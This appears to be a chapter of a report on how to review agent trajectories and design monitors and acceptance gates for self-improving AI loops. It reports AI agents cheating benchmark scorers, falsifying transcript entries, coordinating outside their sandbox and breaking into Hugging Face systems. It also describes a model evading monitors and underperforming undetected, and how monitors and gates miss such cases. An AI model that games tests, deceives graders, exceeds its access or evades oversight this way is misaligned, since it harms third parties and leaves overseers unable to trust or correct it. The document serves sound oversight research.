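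### Why winners need closer reading

A loop keeps candidates for their scores, so it also collects whatever inflates a score. Say that ten of 1,000 candidates exploit the scoring code and that the loop keeps the 20 highest scorers. If the exploit works well, all ten will be among the 20. Half of the surviving versions then cheat, although only 1% of the candidates did. A random sample of all the runs would consist mostly of trajectories from versions that the loop had already discarded. (Selection also favours candidates that were merely lucky, which more testing can correct better than reading can.)

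A bad winning version also does more damage, because later versions build on it and it may go into real use. Reviewers should also trace its ancestors and read the runs from the rounds that introduced the main changes.

After cheating on its public leaderboard, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work on a computer's command line, began requiring developers to submit the trajectory of every passing trial. An AI judge examines them all, and a pass that depended on a loophole, such as a solution found online, scores zero. One submitted agent, ForgeCode, began each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several trials it downloaded the solution into that file, so a reader who skipped the opening steps would have seen only an agent competently following its instructions.

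### Keeping a random share

Directed reading finds the faults that the people who wrote its rules expected. If all ten bad trajectories are outside the 2,000 that touched permissions or scoring code, reading 300 of those 2,000 will find none of them. If the proposer's owner feeds the findings back into the loop, the proposer may also adapt by producing candidates that avoid the patterns used to select trajectories for reading.

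Some trajectories should therefore still be chosen at random, by a draw that the loop can neither predict nor edit. With a third of a 300-trajectory budget, reviewers could read 100 random trajectories. This sample would have only a 1% chance of including one of the ten bad trajectories, so it is a poor way to catch rare events. But if reviewers find no faults in it, it puts an upper bound of 3% on the rate of faults that nobody thought to look for. If they find something that no rule would have selected, they can add a rule for it.

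Reading a random sample from each stratum also lets readers estimate the overall rate of bad trajectories without bias. Suppose they read 150 random trajectories from the group of 2,000 and find 15 bad, then read 150 from the other 98,000 and find one. The raw rate is 16 out of 300, or 5.3%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all trajectories gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.67%, or about 0.85%, so reporting the raw rate would overstate the problem about sixfold.

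### When reading overturns a score

A score records whether the final output passed, but not how the agent produced it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators cannot trust scores without systematically studying the records behind them, a practice they call log analysis. Their main case is τ-bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy.

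The usual measure on this benchmark is pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts, averaged over the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined results from 13 models. They started from tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse, which is unexpected if a task measures capability. They then wrote criteria for a flawed task, had two models apply them to the records, and checked every task by hand. One model flagged 33 tasks and the other flagged 35, while the researchers judged 25 to be flawed. In nine of these, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

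Those two averages imply that the excluded tasks had an average pass^5 of about 1.6%, so removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would also have roughly doubled the average. The higher figure is justified because there is good evidence that the excluded tasks were flawed. A separate check by an Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also excluded here. However, the search criteria applied only to failed runs, so they could not uncover flaws that had let agents pass undeservedly.

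Reading the records also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break policy, for example by granting an improper refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

In June 2026, reading the records lowered a model's score. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes, as an acceptance gate that recorded only passes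 and failures would have done, gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

Flawed tasks don't always change which agent looks best. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of 19 agents (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). This is reassuring for a gate that only compares versions, but less so over a long run, because a self-improvement loop searches for anything that raises the score and can adopt a change that exploits a flaw ordinary agents rarely use.

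Kirgis and colleagues also argue that money is better spent on reading a few records closely than on more test runs. They are clearly right about τ-bench, because more runs can't correct a wrong answer key.

### What a reader records

A reader's notes have to let someone else check the verdict and let a statistician use it. For its AI-assisted reviews, NIST records a score for each transcript, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Human readers can use the same form. For a self-improving loop, they should add:

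- the agent's version and parent, the task, and the version of the evaluator
- whether the trajectory came from the random draw or from a particular rule, and how large that group was
- how much of it they read
- the official result, and whether they agree with it
- the fault and its severity, and whether it lay in the agent or in the task
- any action that followed, such as blocking the candidate

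Nobody can calculate the weighted rate without the second entry. The official result matters because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs does little to inflate a score. Such cheating can still be dangerous, so a safety review should count it.

Readers also need the agent's full instructions, or they cannot tell a shortcut from a permitted method. NIST found that supplying the intended solution made its AI-assisted review more reliable, and this would probably help human reviewers too.

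The message numbers should point to the agent's actions as well as its own account of them. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When testers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

A second person should read some of the same trajectories without seeing the first verdict, because even careful readers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of the 50 airline tasks. How much such disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the reading. Someone looking for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, which are quick to check, but should worry about cases that both readers missed. Someone estimating how often agents cheat has to worry about false alarms as well as missed cases, since either will distort the rate.

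## Using AI monitors to read what people cannot

People can't read most of the trajectories from a large loop, however well they choose which ones to read. An AI monitor can read them all and pass a small number to people, who then depend on its judgement of the rest. To know how far they can trust the monitor, they need to know how often it misses a bad trajectory, which is hard to measure.

### From a record to a correction

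Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug but deletes the failing test instead. The software around the agent first has to save the whole trajectory where the agent cannot alter it. The monitor then reads this record and checks it against a written list of things to look for. In its technical report on a July 2026 security incident, OpenAI includes deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and destructive behaviour in such a list. In this example, the monitor has to notice both that the test is gone and that nobody asked the agent to remove it.

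A monitor has to read whole sequences of actions, as the earlier data-theft example showed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private answers to a problem and got past a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the sequence of actions as it grows and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

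The monitor gives each suspicious trajectory a severity score, and only those above a threshold go to a person. Someone has to decide whether the score should reflect what the agent tried to do or what actually happened. When OpenAI tested its new monitor, the company judged all the misses to be low severity. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. The owner of a self-improving loop might score that miss higher, because a later version of the model could issue the same command and succeed.

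A reviewer then decides whether the alert is real, and somebody corrects the fault. In the example, that means rejecting the candidate, checking any versions built on it, and changing the evaluator so that deleting a test no longer earns a pass. It may also mean changing the monitor's instructions. If the loop automatically rejects every flagged candidate, the bad candidates that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect. Their descendants may inherit whatever made them hard to detect, so the detection rate can fall over many rounds even though the monitor stays the same.

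### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI published figures from a pipeline of this kind in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, the company had run it for five months on tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were provoking the agents to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim.

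A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. The monitor reviewed trajectories after the agents had acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand says faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

These figures cover coding agents that OpenAI's staff used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company monitored many training runs of its frontier models and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. But its technical report says that monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than research workloads. The March figures therefore do not show how agents behaved in evaluations that the monitors did not read.

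The alert figures also don't give a detection rate, because a monitor that flags nothing would produce no alerts at the highest level too. The best evidence that OpenAI's monitor does catch problems is that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. But employees report only what they notice, so a monitor could match all their reports and still miss failures too subtle for people to see, which are the ones its owner most needs it to find.

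### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when bad trajectories are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 trajectories are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 90 bad trajectories and about 1,000 harmless ones. People then have to read about 1,090 cases, of which about one in twelve is bad.

At the earlier estimate of 2.6 hours per trajectory, this takes about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 working years. Reading all one million trajectories would take about 1,300 working years. The labour saved is sensitive to the monitor's false-alarm rate, as the table shows for a monitor that catches 90% of bad trajectories at every false-alarm rate.

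| Bad trajectories in 1,000,000 | False-alarm rate | Cases people read | Real cases | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,900 | 900 | 47% |

The lower rows show that the share of alerts that are real cases also falls when the agent improves. A reviewer who finds nine real cases in a thousand alerts may conclude that the monitor is useless and start dismissing its alerts, although its accuracy has not changed.

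A second, more careful monitor can reread the flagged cases. If it kept 95% of the real ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, people would read about 186 cases instead of 1,090, and 86 would be real. But the two monitors together would miss about 14 trajectories, up from 10 with the first monitor alone.

The ten trajectories that the first monitor missed are among almost 999,000 unflagged ones. By the sampling formula given earlier, a random check of 1,000 of these has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

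If the check of 1,000 unflagged trajectories finds no bad ones, that is only weak evidence that the monitor works well. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of unflagged trajectories that are bad, or about 3,000 of the 999,000. A monitor that caught 90 bad trajectories and missed 3,000 would have a detection rate of only 3%. A clean check is consistent with both that monitor and one that catches 90% of bad trajectories.

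### Planting cases to measure what a monitor misses

The owner of a loop can measure a monitor's detection rate by planting known bad trajectories in its input and counting how many it flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. If it flags 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. If the reviewers don't know which alerts are planted, the same cases also test the reviewers, like the forced errors AESIA suggests.

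Past incidents can supply test cases for a monitor. OpenAI tested its trajectory-level monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones. But the model did not always repeat the misbehaviour, because its output is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well cannot show whether the monitor catches misbehaviour, so the monitor's owner has to count only the replays in which the model misbehaved. Saved trajectories from the original incident avoid this problem, though they cannot show how an agent would react when a monitor pauses it.

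People had already noticed all of these incidents. Invented cases can include faults that nobody has noticed yet, but only ones that somebody has imagined. A model told to misbehave may also explain its plan more plainly, or hide it more carefully, than one that gradually drifts from its task. In a self-improving loop, the damage may come from forty small changes, which a single planted trajectory won't represent.

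A monitor's detection rate also depends on the mix of faults in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of deleted tests and 20% of slow data leaks. Its detection rate is about 90% on a set with nine deleted tests for every leak, and 59% on a set with equal numbers. Neither figure applies to real trajectories unless they contain the same mix of faults as the set, and nobody knows what mix they contain. The owner should therefore report a rate for each kind of fault. New cases also have to replace old ones, because engineers who tune the monitor until it catches a planted case can no longer use that case to test it.

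### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on those tests, so most of what people know about the agents' conduct comes from reading the records afterwards.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of its 898 tasks are probably impossible, and 198 had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared server. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

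People had seen signs of this well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that the server was compromised, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

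Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. On 19 July, a security tool, rather than anyone reading trajectories, alerted OpenAI about its own systems, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. That day, it also published its account of the monitor that reads whole trajectories.

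OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed what they were doing quite openly in their reasoning text. But OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so this was not a blind test. An earlier page would also have helped only if it had received a better response than the alert of 27 June did.

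Even prompt review leaves agents time to act. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in July. That averages nearly five a minute. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, responders should then pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At July's average pace, agents could take nearly 300 actions in that hour. OpenAI is also working on ways to end an evaluation when nobody answers.

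On paper, the company has closed the gap in coverage. It now requires monitoring of reasoning text in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three people could learn from the records in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

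The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, one person reading at the pace assumed earlier would need about 34 working years to read them. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, many of which managed sub-agents. The agents searched for patterns, picked out passages for people to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

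The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. The two teams read overlapping records and agreed that the agents were trying to cheat, but they described the motive somewhat differently.

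The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had interacted with the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

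To check what was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they had only a little over 90% of that activity in the transcripts, because many transcripts had parts missing. Anyone who reviews a loop can do the same check if they have two separate records of the same events.

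Limits on access and scope left other questions open. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and their agreement with OpenAI barred them from examining how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's safeguards worked. The Decoder reported in July that METR had called for outside investigators to have much of this access, including the ability to run the models and search the training data. OpenAI could also redact the published report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mark.

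### When the records are partly false

Agents deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, which doesn't mean that 7% of all entries were false. In every case that Wijk and colleagues found, the agent was running a small and obvious test. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no agent say it was trying to deceive people.

The 7% comes from an AI search that found 96 such transcripts. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, since a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

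OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI had given them, unless the monitors read a separate record. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it would be unwise to assume that monitors always read accurate records.

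A second record that the agent cannot reach is a good defence, and Hugging Face had one in July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its investigation. The two companies could therefore connect the events without relying on the agents' transcripts. The owner of a loop can similarly keep network and access logs on a separate machine and compare a sample of trajectories with them.

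### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

If a monitor is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, it may treat the same actions as acceptable. Wijk and colleagues had to take this risk seriously because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident.

The investigators found that the analysis agent often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent, running the same model, review the case. It made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents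 on the message board had approved the change.

The investigators saw no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their findings also don't prove that the errors occurred because the models were related. The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes too, such as missing a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and an unrelated model might have been just as lenient. Testing these explanations would require giving the same transcripts to a different company's model and comparing the two models' judgments.

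Using several different models can catch more bad trajectories, but how much it helps depends on whether they miss the same cases. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 of 100 bad trajectories. If their misses are unrelated, only about one trajectory escapes both. If they miss the same ten, all ten still escape and the second monitor adds nothing. Planted cases can show how much the misses overlap. If each monitor misses 20 of 200 planted cases, about two shared misses would suggest that the monitors are independent, while 15 would suggest that the second adds little.

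Alarms that don't depend on a model's judgement avoid the problem more completely. Security tools that looked for unusual network and account activity raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI is now adding tripwires, traps that no legitimate task should set off. A typical tripwire is a fake password, because any attempt to use it is suspicious, however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds. These alarms cover only actions their designers anticipated, so they can't replace a monitor that reads for meaning.

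The practical case for AI readers remains strong. Wijk and colleagues think a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI. They also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so a loop's owner has reason to have people read the original passages behind any important conclusion instead of a model's summary.

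### Reasoning text that reveals less

Monitors work better when an agent's reasoning text shows what it is doing. In July, the agents often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning text, and they seemed uninterested in altering that text even while they tampered with records of their actions. Several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

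OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra provides evidence of that fragility. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

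OpenAI replies that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning text and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

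Obeying an instruction to evade is different from choosing to evade, but that difference doesn't fully resolve the concern. The model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard tests of whether the reasoning text contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. According to The Stack, the card calls the decrease "substantial".

Less readable reasoning also makes evidence of better alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 90% of the cases, Sol would receive 90 flags. Astra would receive 45 if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 90%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 45%. Astra did better in other OpenAI alignment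 tests, so it may well misbehave less, but flag counts can't establish this without a separate measure of how much misbehaviour the monitor catches.

The trend could continue for reasons unrelated to any one model's behaviour. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network several times, so more computation can take place without appearing as text. Experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried mainly that other companies might follow this precedent until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

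Monitors can also read actions. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but those actions were severe. A subtle change to a scoring file might look like routine work unless the agent explained it. The falsified entries in July are another reason not to rely on action records alone.

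The owner of a loop can measure how much its monitor depends on reasoning text by running the monitor on the same planted cases with and without that text. If detection falls from 90% to 50% without the text, moving the agent to a less readable model could lower detection by up to 40 percentage points. The owner should also keep the monitor's verdicts on reasoning text out of the score that the loop optimizes, because otherwise the loop will favour versions whose reasoning text is less incriminating, whether or not they behave better. If the loop changes only the harness, the owner still chooses the model and can keep an older, more readable one, though it will be less capable.

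## Automatic tests that accept or reject a change

Monitors and human readers look for bad behaviour in trajectories, but the acceptance gate usually uses only test scores, and it accepts or rejects most candidates before anyone has read their trajectories. It may accept a change whose higher score was only luck. It may also accept a change that really does improve the score but makes the agent worse in a way the score doesn't measure, and better statistics do not prevent this second error.

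### Gains that come from luck

Suppose a loop makes 80 candidates that would each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and tests each one on 100 tasks. The standard deviation of a measured score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner appears to solve about 62% of tasks. Its expected score on 100 new tasks is only 50%. Testing every candidate on 400 tasks would halve this 12-point overestimate but require four times as many test runs.

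The Darwin Gödel Machine also made 80 versions. Luck could easily explain a rise of five or ten points, but not its rise from 20% to 50%.

The simplest test accepts a changed agent if it solves more tasks than its parent. Liu and Long (2026) call this rule greedy in *Masked Erosion*. An agent's results vary from run to run, so they compared repeated runs of identical agents in batches of 40 tasks. The greedy rule would have accepted an unchanged copy 40% of the time.

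A paired test asks for more evidence. The parent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores every task that both solve or both fail. If the change made no difference, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Let a be the number of tasks that only the candidate solved, b the number that only the parent solved, and n = a + b. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a result at least this good for the candidate:

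p = [C(n, a) + C(n, a + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The gate accepts the candidate if p is at most 5%. A candidate that gains eight tasks and loses two has a p of 56/1,024, or 5.5%, so the gate rejects it. One that gains seven and loses one has the same net gain of six tasks, but its p is 9/256, or 3.5%, so the gate accepts it. If the candidate loses no tasks, five gains are enough to pass. In the comparison of identical agents, this test accepted only 1.3% of the copies.

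Even a sound test may not predict how the candidate will do on new tasks, because the loop may have adapted to the tasks it keeps reusing. In three runs by So and colleagues, GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, chose versions by their scores on 27 tasks. Two of the three final versions gained 11 and 22 points on those tasks. On unseen tasks, the three final versions solved between 35% and 45%, compared with 40% for the starting version.

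*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that evolves harnesses and reports an average gain of 14.5 points across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of these figures come from the best round of a run, and all of them come from the tasks that guided the changes. The larger gains, of up to 44 points, are hard to attribute to luck, but the smaller ones need a test on held-out tasks. If the owner discards even one version because of its held-out score and lets the loop continue, those tasks become part of the gate and are no longer held out.

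### A shrinking error budget

A 5% error rate applies to a single test. If a loop tests 64 changes that make no difference, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%. At the 1.3% error rate measured for identical agents, the chance is still 57%. Checking a test's results repeatedly raises the error rate in a similar way. If an engineer checks after every few tasks and stops as soon as the candidate is ahead, each check is another chance to accept a candidate that is ahead only by luck.

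Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a gate that deals with both problems. An anytime-valid test produces a range for the true gain that holds at the stated error rate however often someone looks and whenever they stop. The range is wider than an ordinary confidence interval, which is the price of being able to stop early. To cover many changes, the gate starts with an error budget for the whole run, δ₀, and gives the k-th test this share of it:

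δ_k = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

The shares add up to δ₀ however long the loop runs. Sengupta points out that with a more obvious formula, which has 2 in place of 3.39, they would add up to 1.69 times δ₀. If δ₀ is 5%, the first test has an error rate of 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the sixty-fourth 0.0013%. At 0.0013%, an exact McNemar test would require 17 tasks gained and none lost, instead of five.

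The candidate and its parent then attempt the same tasks, earning a reward between 0 and 1 on each, and the gate calculates:

L = (lower limit of the range for the gain, at error rate δ_k) − ε × W

The test accepts the candidate if L ≥ −tolerance. W measures how far apart the two sets of rewards are. With equal numbers of runs, it is the average gap between rewards in the same position after each set is sorted from lowest to highest. ε is an estimate of how strongly a change to the agent alters the data on which it will later be judged. Suppose the average gain is 0.08, its lower limit is 0.03, W is 0.08 and ε is 0.25. Then L is 0.03 − (0.25 × 0.08) = 0.01, and the candidate passes even with a tolerance of zero. A higher tolerance would also let through some candidates that are slightly worse than their parents.

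The parts of this gate have published proofs, but Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds when they are combined in a loop that writes its own proposals and changes its own data. The correction also requires a value for ε that may be hard to know. Sengupta left the gate out of the live software-engineering experiments because it took too long to run, so their results are not evidence for it. The gate is also so cautious that it may keep rejecting changes indefinitely.

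### Why no gate is right about every program

Statistics can limit how often a gate errs on the tasks it samples. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can be right about true improvement in every case. The paper defines a gate as any program that takes the current agent p and a candidate q and always finishes with an answer. The gate should accept q if and only if q is better than p.

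The proof needs just a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now build q to run the gate on the pair (p, q) and do the opposite of what the answer implies:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It scores no better than p, so the gate was wrong to accept it.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It scores better than p, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

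The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. The gate is therefore wrong about at least one candidate, whatever method it uses. Moser and colleagues prove the same for a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. A gate that makes random choices can't keep its error rate to one third or less on every input either, because an ordinary program could then always answer correctly by simulating all the gate's coin tosses and taking the majority answer.

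The theorem applies to gates that must be right about every program, however long it runs. It does not rule out a gate that never accepts a bad change but misses some good ones, such as a useless gate that rejects everything. The theorem also does not apply if improvement means a better score within a fixed time limit and the list of proposals is finite, because the gate can then run every candidate up to the limit. A candidate that used the trick would run out of time and score 0, because it would have to run the gate, which would itself be running the candidate up to the limit.

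Real loops test agents in this restricted way, so the theorem is no reason to give up on tests. However, passing these tests doesn't guarantee true improvement. Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted changes in which the time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. This shows only that such a series can exist, and experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary changes behave this way.

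### Safeguards that cover for each other

So and colleagues looked for changes that leave an agent's behaviour almost the same in tests while making it less safe. Their main environment was AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent does errands for a user, with notes that contain login details. In some tasks, called harm tasks here, one note holds another person's working credential, which the agent never needs. The harness contains four safeguards against using it:

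- AUTH labels every note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use a noted credential only if it matches the user's own.
- PROFILE tells it to check, after logging in, that the account is the user's.
- CAUTION forbids it to use anyone else's credentials or act on their accounts.

So and colleagues measured misuse with all 16 combinations of these safeguards. The table gives the results for seven combinations, both for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which they used in most loops, and for the weaker Qwen3-30B.

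| Safeguards present | Harm tasks with misuse, DeepSeek | Harm tasks with misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| All except AUTH | 0.8% | 37% |
| AUTH only | 0% | 13% |
| VERIFY only | 0.8% | 60% |
| CAUTION only | 17% | 47% |
| PROFILE only | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

With DeepSeek, either AUTH or VERIFY is enough to block the misuse. While both are present, the loop can delete one with almost no effect on behaviour, which So and colleagues call a masked deletion. This deletion reduces the harness's margin, which they define as the smallest number of deletions that would take misuse above 5%. The full harness has a margin of 2, since deleting both AUTH and VERIFY raises misuse to 5.8%.

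Masked deletions caused new misuse in 1.6% of harm tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that took the harness over the 5% limit. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four harm tasks, so a gate that checked all four would detect a masked deletion about 6% of the time.

### What different gates let through

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops with ten gate rules. They used AppWorld and OpsSim, a simulated service in which an agent clears out stale entries and might delete some that are still in use. In 393 of the loops, the proposer did nothing but delete one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds. These loops show what a gate accepts when a proposer tries to remove safeguards, but not how often a real proposer would try. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the harness freely.

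The table gives results for five of the rules, each used in six AppWorld loops. A loop lost protection if misuse with DeepSeek rose above 5% at any stage. The last column gives misuse when Qwen3-30B ran the final versions.

| Gate | It accepts a candidate if | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | it solves more tasks than its parent | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
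| Veto | it passes the greedy rule with no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | it passes the greedy rule, and 120 extra harm runs show no new misuse and a rate of 5% or less | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Margin-aware | it passes the greedy rule, and misuse stays at 5% or less with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | it passes the McNemar test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

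The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired gate accepted 4%. A split-half gate, which requires a candidate to do no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one, accepted 44%. The final versions from the greedy loops solved 36% of unseen tasks on average, compared with 40% for the original harness.

Reading the trajectories would not have helped. Together, the greedy, split-half and paired gates accepted 32 deletions that left misuse at or below 5%. The batches used for those decisions included 114 runs of harm tasks, none of which contained new misuse. A person who read all 114 could have truthfully reported that the changes had done no visible harm, even though the margin was shrinking.

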